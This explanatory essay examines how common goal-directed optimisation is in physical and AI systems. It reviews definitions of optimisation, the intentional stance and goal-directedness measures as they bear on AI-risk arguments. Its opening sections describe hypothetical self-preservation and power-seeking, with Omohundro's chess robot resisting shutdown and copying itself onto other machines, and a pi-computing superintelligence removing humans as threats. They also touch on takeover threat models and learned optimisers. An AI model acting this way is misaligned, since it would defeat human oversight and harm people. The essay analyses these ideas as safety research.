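# How likely goal-directed optimisation is to arise in physical and artificial systems

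## The question and its place in the case that AI is dangerous

Goal-directed optimisation is what a system does when it moves towards a particular outcome from many different starting points, and keeps moving towards it after something has knocked it off course. A homing pigeon does this. A thermostat does it in a small way, and a rock in a field does not do it at all. How common such behaviour is, in nature and among machines, matters to people who study the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), because a well-known argument for the danger of advanced AI depends on it. The argument has three steps:

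1. Sufficiently capable AI systems will be goal-directed. That is, people will be able to predict their behaviour well by supposing that they are trying to bring about a certain outcome.
2. For most goals that such a system could have, survival, resources and power are useful.
3. Capable AI systems will therefore tend to protect themselves and to gather resources and power, and this will harm people.

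### Instrumental convergence

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps with a further goal, as a student might take a summer job to pay for a course. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that the same few instrumental goals serve a wide range of final goals. In an early statement of the thesis, *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies they will have unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. On his account, such systems will improve themselves and will spell out their goals as a utility function, a function that gives every outcome a number for how desirable it is. They will then guard that function against changes, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently.

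Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture on the paper, described a chess-playing robot whose utility function rewards winning games. The robot wins no more games once it is switched off, so its utility function ranks almost any action that keeps it running above one that lets it be switched off. More computers would improve its chess, which gives it a reason to break into other machines and copy itself onto them. Both behaviours follow from the goal of winning at chess and the ability to foresee consequences, even though nobody wrote survival or theft into the goal. Omohundro later reduced the self-protection argument to one sentence about chess and the off switch, and reported in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) that his nine-year-old nephew could explain it to friends. He restated the resource argument in *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013),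 writing that most goals require physical and computational resources and that more resources usually make a better outcome possible.

The philosopher Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the thesis its name and its usual wording. Some instrumental values are convergent, he wrote, in the sense that attaining them would raise the chances of the agent's goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. He named five:

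- self-preservation, because an agent that is still around later can still act for its goal
- keeping its final goals unchanged, because a future self with other goals would work for something else
- better reasoning and more knowledge
- better technology
- more resources

Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Filing a tax return is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies, but nobody has a drive to do it. He was describing an agent that works out that something would help and does it for that reason. He expected more intelligent agents to do this more reliably, because they are more likely to notice what would help. He added that the self-preservation argument needs a goal that reaches some way into the future, and that an agent that faces equally powerful rivals, or has no easy way to gather resources, may not find expansion worthwhile.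 How far the thesis holds when stated precisely is disputed.

The argument that AI will cause harm also requires that AI systems have different goals from the people around them. Bostrom supported this premise with his orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system's intelligence places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal can be. If so, intelligence alone would not guarantee benevolence. A superintelligent system whose only final goal was to calculate the digits of pi would, in many situations, have a reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove threats to itself. Humans might be among those threats, and they are made of matter the system could use.

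Carlsmith (2021) explains in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* why this would be worse than an ordinary technical failure. A capable system pursuing a goal that conflicts with human ones would work against people trying to stop it, whereas nuclear fallout is hard to clean up but does not resist the cleanup.

### Why anyone expects AI systems to have goals

Both Omohundro and Bostrom start from an agent that already has a goal. In the lecture, Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to achieve it, so an intelligent system without a goal is a contradiction by his definition. Bostrom took intelligence to be roughly skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, and asked what an agent with that skill and some final goal would do. Instrumental convergence doesn't establish whether an AI system will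 have a goal in the first place. The philosopher Gallow raised this doubt in *Instrumental Divergence* before setting it aside to examine the rest of the argument. He observed that most technology performs tasks without wanting anything, and that one may wonder why a superintelligent system couldn't play chess, write emails and direct air traffic in the same way.

Carlsmith made the assumption explicit. His version of the argument has six premises and concerns systems that do "agentic planning", meaning that they use models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Part of the first premise is that it will be possible and affordable to build such systems by 2070, and the second is that there will be strong incentives to build them. He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, and calculated about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe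 of this kind by 2070. In May 2022 he raised the figure to more than 10%. A reader who thinks goal-directed systems are unlikely would give the early premises a lower probability, which would reduce the total whatever they think of the later premises.

The researcher Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, collected the reasons that people give for expecting goal-directedness. She did so in order to look for holes in them, but her list is a fair summary of the case in favour:

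- Goal-directed behaviour is valuable, for instance economically. The owner of a goal-directed system can hand it an objective and leave the strategy to it. A system without goals might do almost the same mental work, but a person would have to decide what needed doing and ask for it.
- Machine learning may produce goal-directed systems even where the developers did not intend to make one.
- "Coherence arguments" may imply that a system with some goal-directedness will become more strongly goal-directed over time.

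Omohundro illustrated the coherence arguments with a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. The traveller will drive in circles, burning fuel and ending up no better off by his own standards. According to a theorem from economics, an agent is open to losses of this sort unless it behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Business competition and natural selection act against such inconsistencies only where a competitor is currently exploiting them. In Omohundro's view, an AI system able to inspect and rewrite itself could look for all of them in advance and remove any that took few enough resources to fix. The more of them it removed, the more closely it would resemble a maximiser of a single fixed goal.

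Grace doubted that these reasons all concern the same property. Goal-directedness comes in degrees, and she pictured a spectrum that starts with a thermostat and moves through a thermostat that also controls the windows intelligently. It ends with a system that keeps the room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research, influencing the culture and building a mining empire. The danger argument depends on systems being towards the far end. She thought customers might prefer something well short of that, since a system that will do anything to achieve its objective is awkward to own. Coherence arguments, if they work, are a reason to expect systems to move towards the far end. She said she did not know what machine learning most naturally produces.

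### Two questions in one premise

The claim that capable AI systems will be goal-directed conflates two separate questions. The first is how common goal-directed optimisation is among systems in general, from weather to software. The second is whether a system becomes goal-directed by becoming more intelligent.

Even if goal-directed systems are extremely rare among all possible systems, most highly intelligent systems, which are presumably also very rare, might still be goal-directed. If goal-directed systems are instead very common, as they are on any definition broad enough to include thermostats and bacteria, it would remain open whether a machine that gets better at mathematics and planning also becomes more single-minded. Grace's points about economic value and training concern what developers will want and what their methods will produce. Only the coherence arguments describe a change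 inside the system itself. None of these arguments estimates how common goal-directedness is among systems in general, which a person might use as a starting point if they knew nothing about how a particular system came to exist.

### Dynamical systems, objectives and policies

The usual definition broad enough to cover "systems in general" is that of a dynamical system, which is anything with a state that changes over time according to a rule. For example, a swinging pendulum's state is its angle and speed, and the laws of mechanics determine how both change. In other systems, the rule may include chance.

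A system's state space is the set of all states it could be in. A car park with 100 spaces, each either empty or occupied, has 2^100 possible states, or about 10^30, and each added space doubles that number. Large systems have so many possible states that they visit only a tiny fraction of them. The path a system takes through its state space is called its trajectory.

Some trajectories end in the same place. A marble dropped into a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, wherever inside the rim it started. This resting state is an attractor, a set of states into which the system settles. The larger set of starting states that lead to it is the attractor's basin of attraction.

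An objective is a function that scores states or outcomes. Car navigation software, for example, scores every route by its travel time. An engineer would call this objective a loss because the software looks for the smallest score. The score has no effect unless something uses it to compare the routes and pick one.

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation. Grace imagined a household robot whose policy consists only of a huge number of reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway, which together keep the house tidy. An onlooker might well describe the robot as trying to tidy the house, although nothing inside it scores tidiness or compares plans. A different robot could make the same movements by searching through possible plans, and within that one house the two would be hard to tell apart.

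### How developers make a language model

The present dispute centres on large language models, which developers make in two main stages. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose output depends on a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. In the first stage, pretraining, the developers run the network over an enormous body of text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss at that position is −log p, where p is the probability it gave the token that actually followed. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.7 if p was one half and about 4.6 if p was one in a hundred. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce the loss until the predictions are good. To write, the model draws a token from its probabilities, adds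 it to the text and predicts again from the longer text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces whole answers or whole sequences of actions, such as a series of edits to a computer program. Each attempt receives a score, the reward, which may come from human judgements or from an automatic check such as whether the program passes its tests. The algorithm adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more probable.

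A model writing text is a dynamical system. Its state is the text so far, its rule is to predict probabilities for the next token and draw one, and each new token moves it to another point in state space. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10 to the power of 47 possible texts of ten tokens. The model is also a policy, because it produces a next token for any text so far, and in reinforcement learning the developers reward it for what its tokens bring about. Training searches for parameters that do well on an objective. The resulting network may or may not pursue an objective of its own, because a network could in principle achieve a low loss or a high reward with something closer to the reflexes of the household robot.

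The two sides of the 2026 dispute disagree on this point. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper from a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) argued that optimisers of a fixed loss are vanishingly rare among dynamical systems, and that nobody should expect an AI to act as one without considerable effort to make it do so. They added in an accompanying post that this does not automatically become easier as models grow. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a critic replied, partly using words from the language model Claude Opus 4.5, that training does not pick dynamical systems at random, and that AI companies are already making a considerable effort to build systems that solve very hard problems reliably over long periods.

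## What makes a physical system an optimiser

Whether optimisers are rare depends on what counts as one, and researchers have not agreed on a formal definition. *Defining optimization*, a page by the research group Dovetail, reports that people tend to feel they know an optimising system when they see it but struggle to define one. Three proposed definitions matter most for the argument about AI. One measures how unlikely a result is, another describes how a system moves through its states, and the third concerns the procedure running inside it. Some ordinary objects count as optimisers under one definition but not another.

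### Optimisation power in bits

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed measuring optimisation by the smallness of the target that a process hits. The measure needs a preference ordering, which ranks outcomes from worst to best, and some way of telling how large a set of outcomes is. For a finite list, counting is enough:

bits = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one reached ÷ all possible outcomes)

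A process scores 10 bits if only one outcome in 1,024 is at least as good as the one it reaches. Each additional bit halves the fraction of outcomes that are at least as good. In a smaller example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, reaching the second best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least that good.

The number also measures how surprising the result would be without an optimiser, and Yudkowsky took a high score as strong evidence that one was present. A reader objected that this doesn't follow. Suppose any optimiser that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit result is then evidence against an optimiser, even though chance alone produces a result that good only once in 1,024 tries. To judge the evidence, one has to compare how probable the actual result is with an optimiser and without one.

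The score also depends heavily on the list of alternatives. A program that finds the square root of two to within a millionth scores about 23 bits if the alternatives are all the numbers from 0 to 16, evenly weighted. If the alternatives run up to 16,000, the same answer scores about 33 bits. The economist Robin Hanson asked in the comments how the measure differed from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely things. Yudkowsky answered that he did not equate raw bits with intelligence, which he defined as efficient optimisation across many domains.

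A system's optimisation score depends on which outcomes it is assumed to prefer. Any sequence of thirty coin flips scores 30 bits if that exact sequence is assumed to be the goal. Yudkowsky therefore added the condition that supposing a mind wants something must shorten the description of what happens, and that no better description may be available without the mind. A coin that always lands heads fails this condition because its behaviour can be better described without supposing that it wants to land heads.

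### Optimising systems

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from any state in a basin of attraction into a smaller set of target states, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it on the way. The system includes both the thing that does the optimising and the thing it works on. Unlike Yudkowsky's measure, which starts from an agent with preferences and is based on how improbable the result is, Flint's definition requires no separate agent and is based on whether the system recovers from disturbances.

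His first example is a short program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes a number in the direction that lowers an objective. The objective is (x² − 2)², which is zero when x is √2, and its slope is 4x(x² − 2). At each step the program subtracts a thousandth of the slope from its current guess. From a guess of 1 the slope is −4, so the next guess is 1.004, and the program continues until the slope is almost zero. Pausing it and overwriting the guess with, say, 3 changes how long it takes but not the answer. Most software doesn't recover from interference like this. For example, overwriting a variable while a web server is using it will probably cause an error or a crash.

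With the step size in Flint's code, only some first guesses lead to √2, although he wrote that any number would work. Guesses between 0 and about 15.8 lead to √2, and small negative guesses lead to −√2. A guess of 100 sends the program to about −3,900 on its next step, and its guesses then grow in size without limit. This fits his more general remark that every basin has an outer rim, and that a system "dies" when it goes over the rim and no longer returns.

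The same description fits a team of builders in a sealed chamber with food, power, materials and a blueprint. If someone takes down a few walls overnight, the builders put them back and still finish the house in the blueprint. But if someone scrambles the atoms in the chamber thoroughly enough, no builders are left to build it.

Optimisation comes in degrees on this account. A ball in a valley is an optimising system because it still reaches the bottom after a push, but it is a weak one because a barrier across the slope would stop it. A robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom could lift it over the barrier. The ball and robot together withstand more kinds of disturbance than the ball alone, which Flint called a stronger degree of optimisation.

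An observer can point to the part of the robot that does the optimising, but a tree has no such part. It grows towards full size from a seed or a sapling, and can grow a new trunk after being cut off at the base. Its DNA isn't that part, because every cell holds a copy and the DNA does nothing without the cell's machinery and the tree's supply of water and energy. Natural selection explains why trees exist, but it doesn't make an individual tree grow.

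### Search inside the system

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) define an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Under this definition, a system's outward effects alone don't determine whether it is an optimiser.

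Planning algorithms are optimisers in this sense, and so is the algorithm that trains a neural network, since it searches through settings of the network's parameters. A network that sorts photographs generally isn't an optimiser, although one produced it. Hubinger and colleagues made the same distinction between plants, which follow heuristics that evolution selected, and humans, whose brains also run goal-directed searches. Those searches are how people came to do things that were new to evolution, such as building computers. A network that itself searches as a result of training is called a learned optimiser, or mesa-optimiser.

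Without the requirement that the objective be inside the system, everything would count as an optimiser. For example, a brick perfectly maximises the function that equals 1 if the brick does what it in fact does and 0 otherwise.

Taken strictly, though, the requirement excludes some standard optimisation algorithms. Repeating the instruction "replace y with y(1.5 − xy²/2)" brings a suitable first guess for y closer and closer to 1/√x. The instruction is derived from an objective but doesn't contain it. Flint's program has a line that computes the objective, but no other line uses the result, so deleting that line would not change the answer. A looser requirement would be that someone can work out the objective fairly directly from the mechanism, without running the whole process.

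Hubinger and colleagues cared about search because they expected it to give a system a coherent objective, though they conceded in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for one. Grace's household robot, which keeps a house tidy using only reflexes, would behave coherently without search.

### Bottle caps, livers and other hard cases

Much of this discussion goes back to *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, in which Filan criticised a family of definitions that includes Yudkowsky's. Under these definitions, a system optimises a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system did not exist or did something random.

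A bottle cap passes this test, because it keeps in water that would otherwise evaporate or spill. Filan thought it absurd to conclude that the cap is optimising for water in the bottle. It is a rigid object, and its designer was the optimiser. Yudkowsky can avoid the conclusion because "rigid object" is a simpler description than "optimiser". That made Filan uneasy, since a system can be predictable from its source code and still be optimising. He therefore added the case of his own liver, which is too complicated for a simple description. Without it he would be dead and have no income, and it would be hard to find a change in its behaviour that would raise his bank balance. Yet the liver is not optimising his bank balance. It detoxifies and makes proteins, and he allowed that it "sort of optimises" some aspects of digestion.

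The comparison can also exclude a real optimiser, as Filan later argued in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. The title refers to thought experiments in which a person acts by choice but could not have done otherwise. Suppose a chess program has an identical backup that would take over if the first program vanished. Removing the first program would then make no difference to the result, even though that program is plainly choosing moves to win.

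Filan wanted a definition based on a system's internal algorithm, so that someone could check whether the system is an optimiser before running it. In a later review of his post, he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had found one. One of his readers preferred to look at the range of conditions under which a system succeeds. The reader imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms, whose goal is to stay on its bottle. Both this cap and an ordinary one keep the water in, but people can unscrew the ordinary cap and could not expect to remove the superintelligent one.

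The table applies the three notions to nine systems. Flint, Filan and Hubinger's group judged some of the cases themselves, and the other entries apply their definitions.

| System | Bits of optimisation power | Optimising system | Search-based optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | Some, if the ordering favours the bottom, but gravity is the better description | Yes, weakly | No |
| Bottle cap | Some for keeping water in, but "rigid object" is the better description | No, because the target set is as large as the basin | No |
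| Cooling metal bar | Almost none, because nearly all arrangements of the particles have an even temperature | No if one counts arrangements of particles, yes if one counts temperatures | No |
| Decaying leaf | Almost none, for the same reason | No if one counts arrangements of particles, yes if one counts visible features | No |
| Thermostat | 5, if the room could equally be at any of 32 temperatures and one is right | Yes, together with the heater and the room | No, because it follows a fixed rule and compares no options |
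| Tree | A great many, because almost all arrangements of the same atoms are a haze of gas | Yes, with no separate part in charge | No |
| Liver | Many, if the ordering ranks the owner's income | The person and the economy together are one; the liver alone has no clear verdict | No |
| Gradient descent finding √2 | About 23, for an answer within a millionth among numbers from 0 to 16 | Yes | Yes, on the looser reading of "represented" |
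| Chess program | Many, because random moves almost never beat a good player | Yes, together with the board and an opponent it can beat | Yes |

Only the two computer programs count as optimisers under all three definitions. A claim that optimisers are rare could be true of systems that search but false of optimising systems in Flint's sense.

### Objections to Flint's definition

Flint said that an optimising system is very close to a dynamical system with an attractor. A reader's review on the page of *The ground of optimization* argued that it is exactly that, and that the clause about disturbances adds nothing, because a system that stays inside the basin of attraction after a disturbance must still head for the target. This seems mathematically right, but the clause is useful in practice because it draws attention to which disturbances a system can absorb and how large they can be. *Defining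 optimization* accepts that attractors are optimisers, but treats them as the boring kind and agents as the more interesting kind.

The reviewer's more serious complaint was that the definition misses what is distinctive about AI. An agent can steer many different worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in, so it has to learn. Without that requirement, a category of "optimisation risks" would have to include runaway global warming and pandemics, because bacteria optimise for infection. Those dangers call for very different solutions. Flint distinguished goal-directed agents from optimising systems in general, but the reviewer was right that he did not explain the difference.

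Another objection is that comparing the size of the basin with the size of the target set can overstate a system's power as an optimiser. One can add imaginary dimensions to any system's state space, with a rule that resets them all to zero at every step. Ten extra yes-or-no dimensions make the basin 1,024 times larger and leave the target set as it was, so the system looks like a much more powerful optimiser although nothing about it has changed. Flint insisted on describing the physical states of a complete system, which excludes purely imaginary dimensions but not a real computer that keeps setting a variable to zero. Doubling the memory that holds the variable vastly enlarges the basin without making the task harder in any interesting sense.

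Infinite state spaces raise a related difficulty. *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* gives the example of a square-root program, which may move from the positive numbers to a small neighbourhood of the root. Both sets are infinite and, in the mathematical sense, equally large, so counting their members cannot show that the target is smaller. One can compare their lengths instead, but then somebody has to choose the measure.

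Some optimisation methods do not improve a solution step by step. For example, a program can find the lowest point of a suitable function by writing down a formula for its slope and solving for where the slope is zero. Flint called this a fascinating case, and he could point out that the running program still passes through a series of physical states in the computer's memory. But that path is not robust, because overwriting an intermediate result halfway through the algebra will usually make the answer wrong. By Yudkowsky's measure, the algebraic program scores exactly as many bits as a gradient descent program that reaches the same answer.

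A traveller who wants to go as fast as possible has no set of target states, because a higher speed would always be better. Flint had noticed the same thing in his discussion of the liver, where the person's bank balance has no upper limit and the target becomes "a continuous gradient". Dovetail avoids the problem by defining an optimising system as one whose trajectory goes up a given ordering of states, so the traveller qualifies for as long as the speed keeps rising. This definition leaves open how the ordering is chosen, and a person could invent one afterwards to fit any sequence of events. *Defining optimization* does not treat that as a serious threat, but it requires a good definition to deal with it.

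### The problem of entropy

The deepest difficulty with Flint's definition comes from physics. He defined optimising systems as physically closed, but a closed system described in full detail cannot do what the definition requires. A full description gives the position and momentum of every particle. By Liouville's theorem, a standard result of classical mechanics, any set of such states keeps the same volume in state space as time passes. The set may stretch and twist into thin threads, but it never shrinks, so a large basin cannot flow into a smaller target set.

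A simpler case shows why. Suppose a system has a finite number of states and a reversible rule, so that two different states never lead to the same next state. If it is run from each of 1,000 different states, then after any given number of steps the runs are still in 1,000 different states, so they cannot all be in a target set of ten.

Yet balls do come to rest at the bottom of valleys. This is possible because "the ball is at the bottom" is a coarse description that covers an enormous number of detailed states. As the ball slows down, its energy turns into heat in the ground and the air. Two balls released from different places end up in the same spot but leave the surrounding atoms jiggling differently. The information about where each ball started is now in the motion of those atoms, which the coarse description doesn't include.

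A system can also push disorder outside itself. Physicists measure disorder by entropy, which increases with the number of detailed states a system could be in, given what one knows about it. Yudkowsky gave the example of a switch that could be at 0 or 1, where the fate of the world depends on which. Forcing the switch to 1 removes one bit of uncertainty about it, and the second law of thermodynamics requires that bit to go somewhere else, for instance into a photon of waste heat. Optimisation in his sense is possible only because people care about some variables, such as the switch's position, and not others, such as the photon's state.

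This also answers a reader's reply to Flint about the bottle cap. The reader imagined a cap that lets water molecules into the bottle but not out. In a sealed room, every water molecule would eventually enter and stay, so the bottle would become an optimising system. Such a cap is physically impossible unless something supplies it with energy and carries heat away.

Flint did not see entropy as much of a problem, although any of his systems would exhaust its power source and decay into a uniform gas if left for long enough in a sealed chamber. He suggested either assuming an outside power source or asking only whether the system moves towards its target up to some fixed time. *Defining optimization* reaches a similar view by considering ergodic systems, where optimisation can only be temporary because trajectories eventually spread out over the whole state space.

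The metal bar and the leaf are harder to classify. A bar settles to an even temperature from almost any starting pattern of heat, and a leaf rots into soil from a wide range of starting conditions. When readers asked whether these were optimisers, Flint replied that the supposed target set is nearly the whole state space. Most ways of distributing energy among the particles of a bar give it an even temperature, so the bar is only moving into the set that contains almost all of its possible states. He had excluded the universe as a whole for the same reason, or at most allowed it to be an extremely weak optimising system.

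But the ball in the valley also fails by that standard, because there are vastly more ways for the atoms to share out the ball's energy as heat than for the ball to keep rolling. If one counts detailed states, the ball is ruled out, like the metal bar. If one counts the ball's positions instead, it seems fair to count a leaf's colours too, and then a leaf turning yellow in the sun is an optimising system, as is a knife that gets blunter with use. Flint accepted that the ball qualifies. He even accepted a billiard table, provided that the target is "all the balls have stopped" and not one particular arrangement, and he said that he had aimed to get away from the picture of an agent acting on a separate world. That aim is reasonable, but the definition gives no rule for choosing how to describe a system, and any estimate of how common optimising systems are depends on that choice.

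### Retargetability

Flint's further test, retargetability, separates a thermostat from a ball more clearly than his basic definition does. A system is retargetable if a tiny physical change makes it optimise just as robustly for something else. Changing a few memory cells in a robot that carries a vase to one table can make it carry the vase to another. Reversing a sign in the code of the robot in the valley can make it push the ball to the highest point.

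A thermostat's target temperature depends on a small part of the heating system, and most of the machinery would serve another target equally well. If someone turns the dial, the same heater warms the same room to a different temperature and still corrects for an open window. If the thermometer reads two degrees too low, the room ends up two degrees too warm. Fitting a somewhat stronger heater, however, leaves the final temperature about where it was. With a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley, no similarly small change to the ball alone would make it settle somewhere else. One would have to dig a new valley, and the digging would be about as large as the effect.

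Trees are an intermediate case. Flint thought that making a tree grow leaves of a different shape would require changing the genetic code in all of its cells at once. The program in the table that finds √2 will find √3 instead if someone changes the 2 subtracted in its slope to a 3. A chess program will search for ways to lose if the sign of its scores is reversed.

Being easy to redirect also makes a system easier to break. Few microscopic changes would stop a ball from reaching the bottom of a valley, but a single altered bit in the wrong place can disable the robot. Flint suggested that retargetability may come close to what people mean by an agent. It also makes Bostrom's orthogonality thesis easy to picture, because the skill stays the same while the goal changes. A thermostat is retargetable but harmless, since it can steer only the temperature of a room.

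## When a system can be said to have a goal

It is hard to say why a thermostat seems to have a goal of sorts and a falling stone does not. If anything can count as a goal, every behaviour perfectly serves some goal.

### A goal for every behaviour

The AI safety researcher Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, gave a simple recipe for finding it. Take the system's policy and build a utility function from it, where h is everything that has happened so far and a is an action:

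U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

Any policy can be turned into a utility function that gives a system 1 at every step where it acts as the policy does, and less where it acts differently. Every policy therefore maximises the utility function built from it. For example, a brick maximises the utility function that rewards "doing what it in fact does".

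Suppose a robot only twitches, jerking its left arm, then its right, right, left and right over five steps. A utility function built from this behaviour gives one point for each jerk that matches the sequence, so this robot gets five points and a robot that jerked the wrong arm at any step would get at most four. But nobody could write this function without already knowing what the robot would do, so it can't be used to predict the robot's behaviour.

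This goal also gives the robot no reason to protect itself. If its battery runs down, it lies still, which also gets the maximum score because that is what this robot does with a flat battery. A capable robot whose goal was to twitch as many times as possible would have a reason to guard its battery and store spare parts. Both robots maximise a utility function, but only the second resembles the agents that Omohundro and Bostrom worried about.

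Shah argued against the claim that the coherence arguments let one infer goal-directedness from intelligence alone. He left open that people might build goal-directed systems for other reasons. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* observes that coherence is compatible with any behaviour, so coherence cannot imply goal-directedness under any definition that excludes some behaviour.

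Saying that a system has a goal is informative only if we restrict what counts as a goal. One restriction is to count only goals about the state the world ends up in, regardless of how it got there. This excludes a utility function built to fit a robot's twitches, but it also excludes some ordinary goals, such as winning a race without cheating. Another restriction is to count only simple goals. "Keep the room at 20 degrees" is short, whereas the twitching robot's utility function is as long as a full description of its behaviour. But simplicity isn't sufficient, because a system that always picks the action whose name comes first in the alphabet follows a very simple rule, and few people would call that a goal.

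### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three stances an observer can take to predict a system's behaviour. An observer taking the physical stance works from the laws of physics and what the system is made of. One taking the design stance assumes that each part does its job, as an engineer does when reading a circuit diagram. One taking the intentional stance assumes that the system has beliefs and desires and acts rationally on them. On Dennett's view, a system has goals if an observer can predict it well using the intentional stance, and there is no further fact to discover inside it.

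A beginner playing the world chess champion can't predict the champion's moves, but can predict the result by assuming that the champion wants to win. Assuming a goal is a hindrance when explaining the motion of a thrown stone, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola rather than some other path, while Newton's laws give the path directly.

The phrase "predicts it well" needs a standard, because people take up the intentional stance very readily. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that picked out keywords in what a user typed and turned the user's sentences into questions. Users quickly became attached to it, although everything it did followed from a short list of rules.

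### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the stance into a calculation. An observer records a system's behaviour and compares two explanations. If the system is a "device", it follows a rule that leads from what it senses to what it does. If it is an "agent", it takes the actions that best achieve some goal, apart from occasional mistakes. With even odds at the start, Bayes' rule gives:

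P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) ÷ [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Each probability on the right is a weighted average over every agent, or every device, on the observer's list. The calculation penalises a very flexible kind of explanation, because one that could have fitted many different behaviours gives each of them only a little probability.

Orseau and colleagues tried it on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's next move depends only on its last move and what is in the cell ahead, which makes 24 possible situations. With four moves available in each situation, there are 4²⁴ possible rules, or about 280 trillion. An agent has one of only four goals, one for each balloon.

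When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 940 times as probable under the agent explanation as under the device explanation. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, its path was more than 200 million times as probable under the device explanation. A route that took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough still favoured the agent explanation, because that balloon was hard to reach by any route. Random moves fitted both explanations badly, but the device explanation was more probable, at 92%.

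Two of their informal examples are a thermostat and the policy network of AlphaGo, a system that plays the board game Go. The thermostat sits on a "knife edge" because the mechanical description, "if it is too cold, heat", is about as simple as the goal description, "keep the temperature near the setting". AlphaGo's policy network can choose a move from the board position without looking ahead, so it is not a search-based optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. But a mechanical description of it would be mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a good deal.

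Whether a system counts as having a goal depends on which agents and devices the observer lists as possible explanations. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The observer favoured the device explanation when the listed agents had to keep a single goal, but strongly favoured the agent explanation when they could switch goals. No listed agent had the goal of following walls or running in circles, so those behaviours were unlikely to count as goal-directed.

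The observer's computing power matters too. If an observer compares descriptions only by length, a device description can include a whole planning program, so the agent description can be shorter by at most the length of that program. Orseau and colleagues suggested penalising descriptions for running time as well. This fits Dennett's view that people talk about goals because simulating the physics is too much work.

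### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, used chance as the comparison and left out the device. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is the amount by which a supposed goal improves on random guessing as a prediction of what the system does. For a system that takes a series of decisions and can see the state it is in, it comes to:

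MEG = max over β of E[ Σ ( log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here d is the action the system takes in situation s, and n is the number of actions open to it. The sum runs over all its decisions, and E is the average over what the system actually does. π_β is the prediction derived from the goal. It should not assume that only perfect agents have goals, so it has an adjustable level of competence, β. For each level of success at the goal, MacDermott and colleagues took the most random policy that achieves it, in order to assume as little else as possible. With a single decision this gives:

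π_β(d | s) = exp(β × U(d, s)) ÷ Σ exp(β × U(d′, s))

where U(d, s) is the expected utility of the action and the sum runs over all the available actions d′. At β = 0 the prediction is pure chance, and as β grows the best action becomes almost certain.

The paper's example is a mouse in the middle of a row of squares, with cheese at the left or right end with equal probability. The mouse sees where the cheese is and moves left or right. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. Suppose the mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting prediction also gives this move a probability of 80%, which requires β = log 2. Its average log-probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50 with natural logarithms. Random guessing scores log ½, or −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese has the maximum MEG, 0.69.

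The same formula gives the other values below, including those for a different goal, ending up on the left.

| What the mouse does | MEG for the cheese | MEG for ending up on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes towards the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Goes towards it 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 |
| Moves at random | 0 | 0 |
| Always goes away from it | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0.69 |

On MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness, a mouse that reliably avoids the cheese scores as high as one that reliably finds it, because neither result seems likely to be an accident. They noted that the avoider's score could be given a minus sign to distinguish the two.

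Multiplying all the utilities by two does not change the score, and a system always scores zero for an outcome it cannot affect. The maximum score grows with the size of the task, so a score means little unless the task is also known. For example, the maximum is 13.9 for a task with ten moves and four possible directions for each move.

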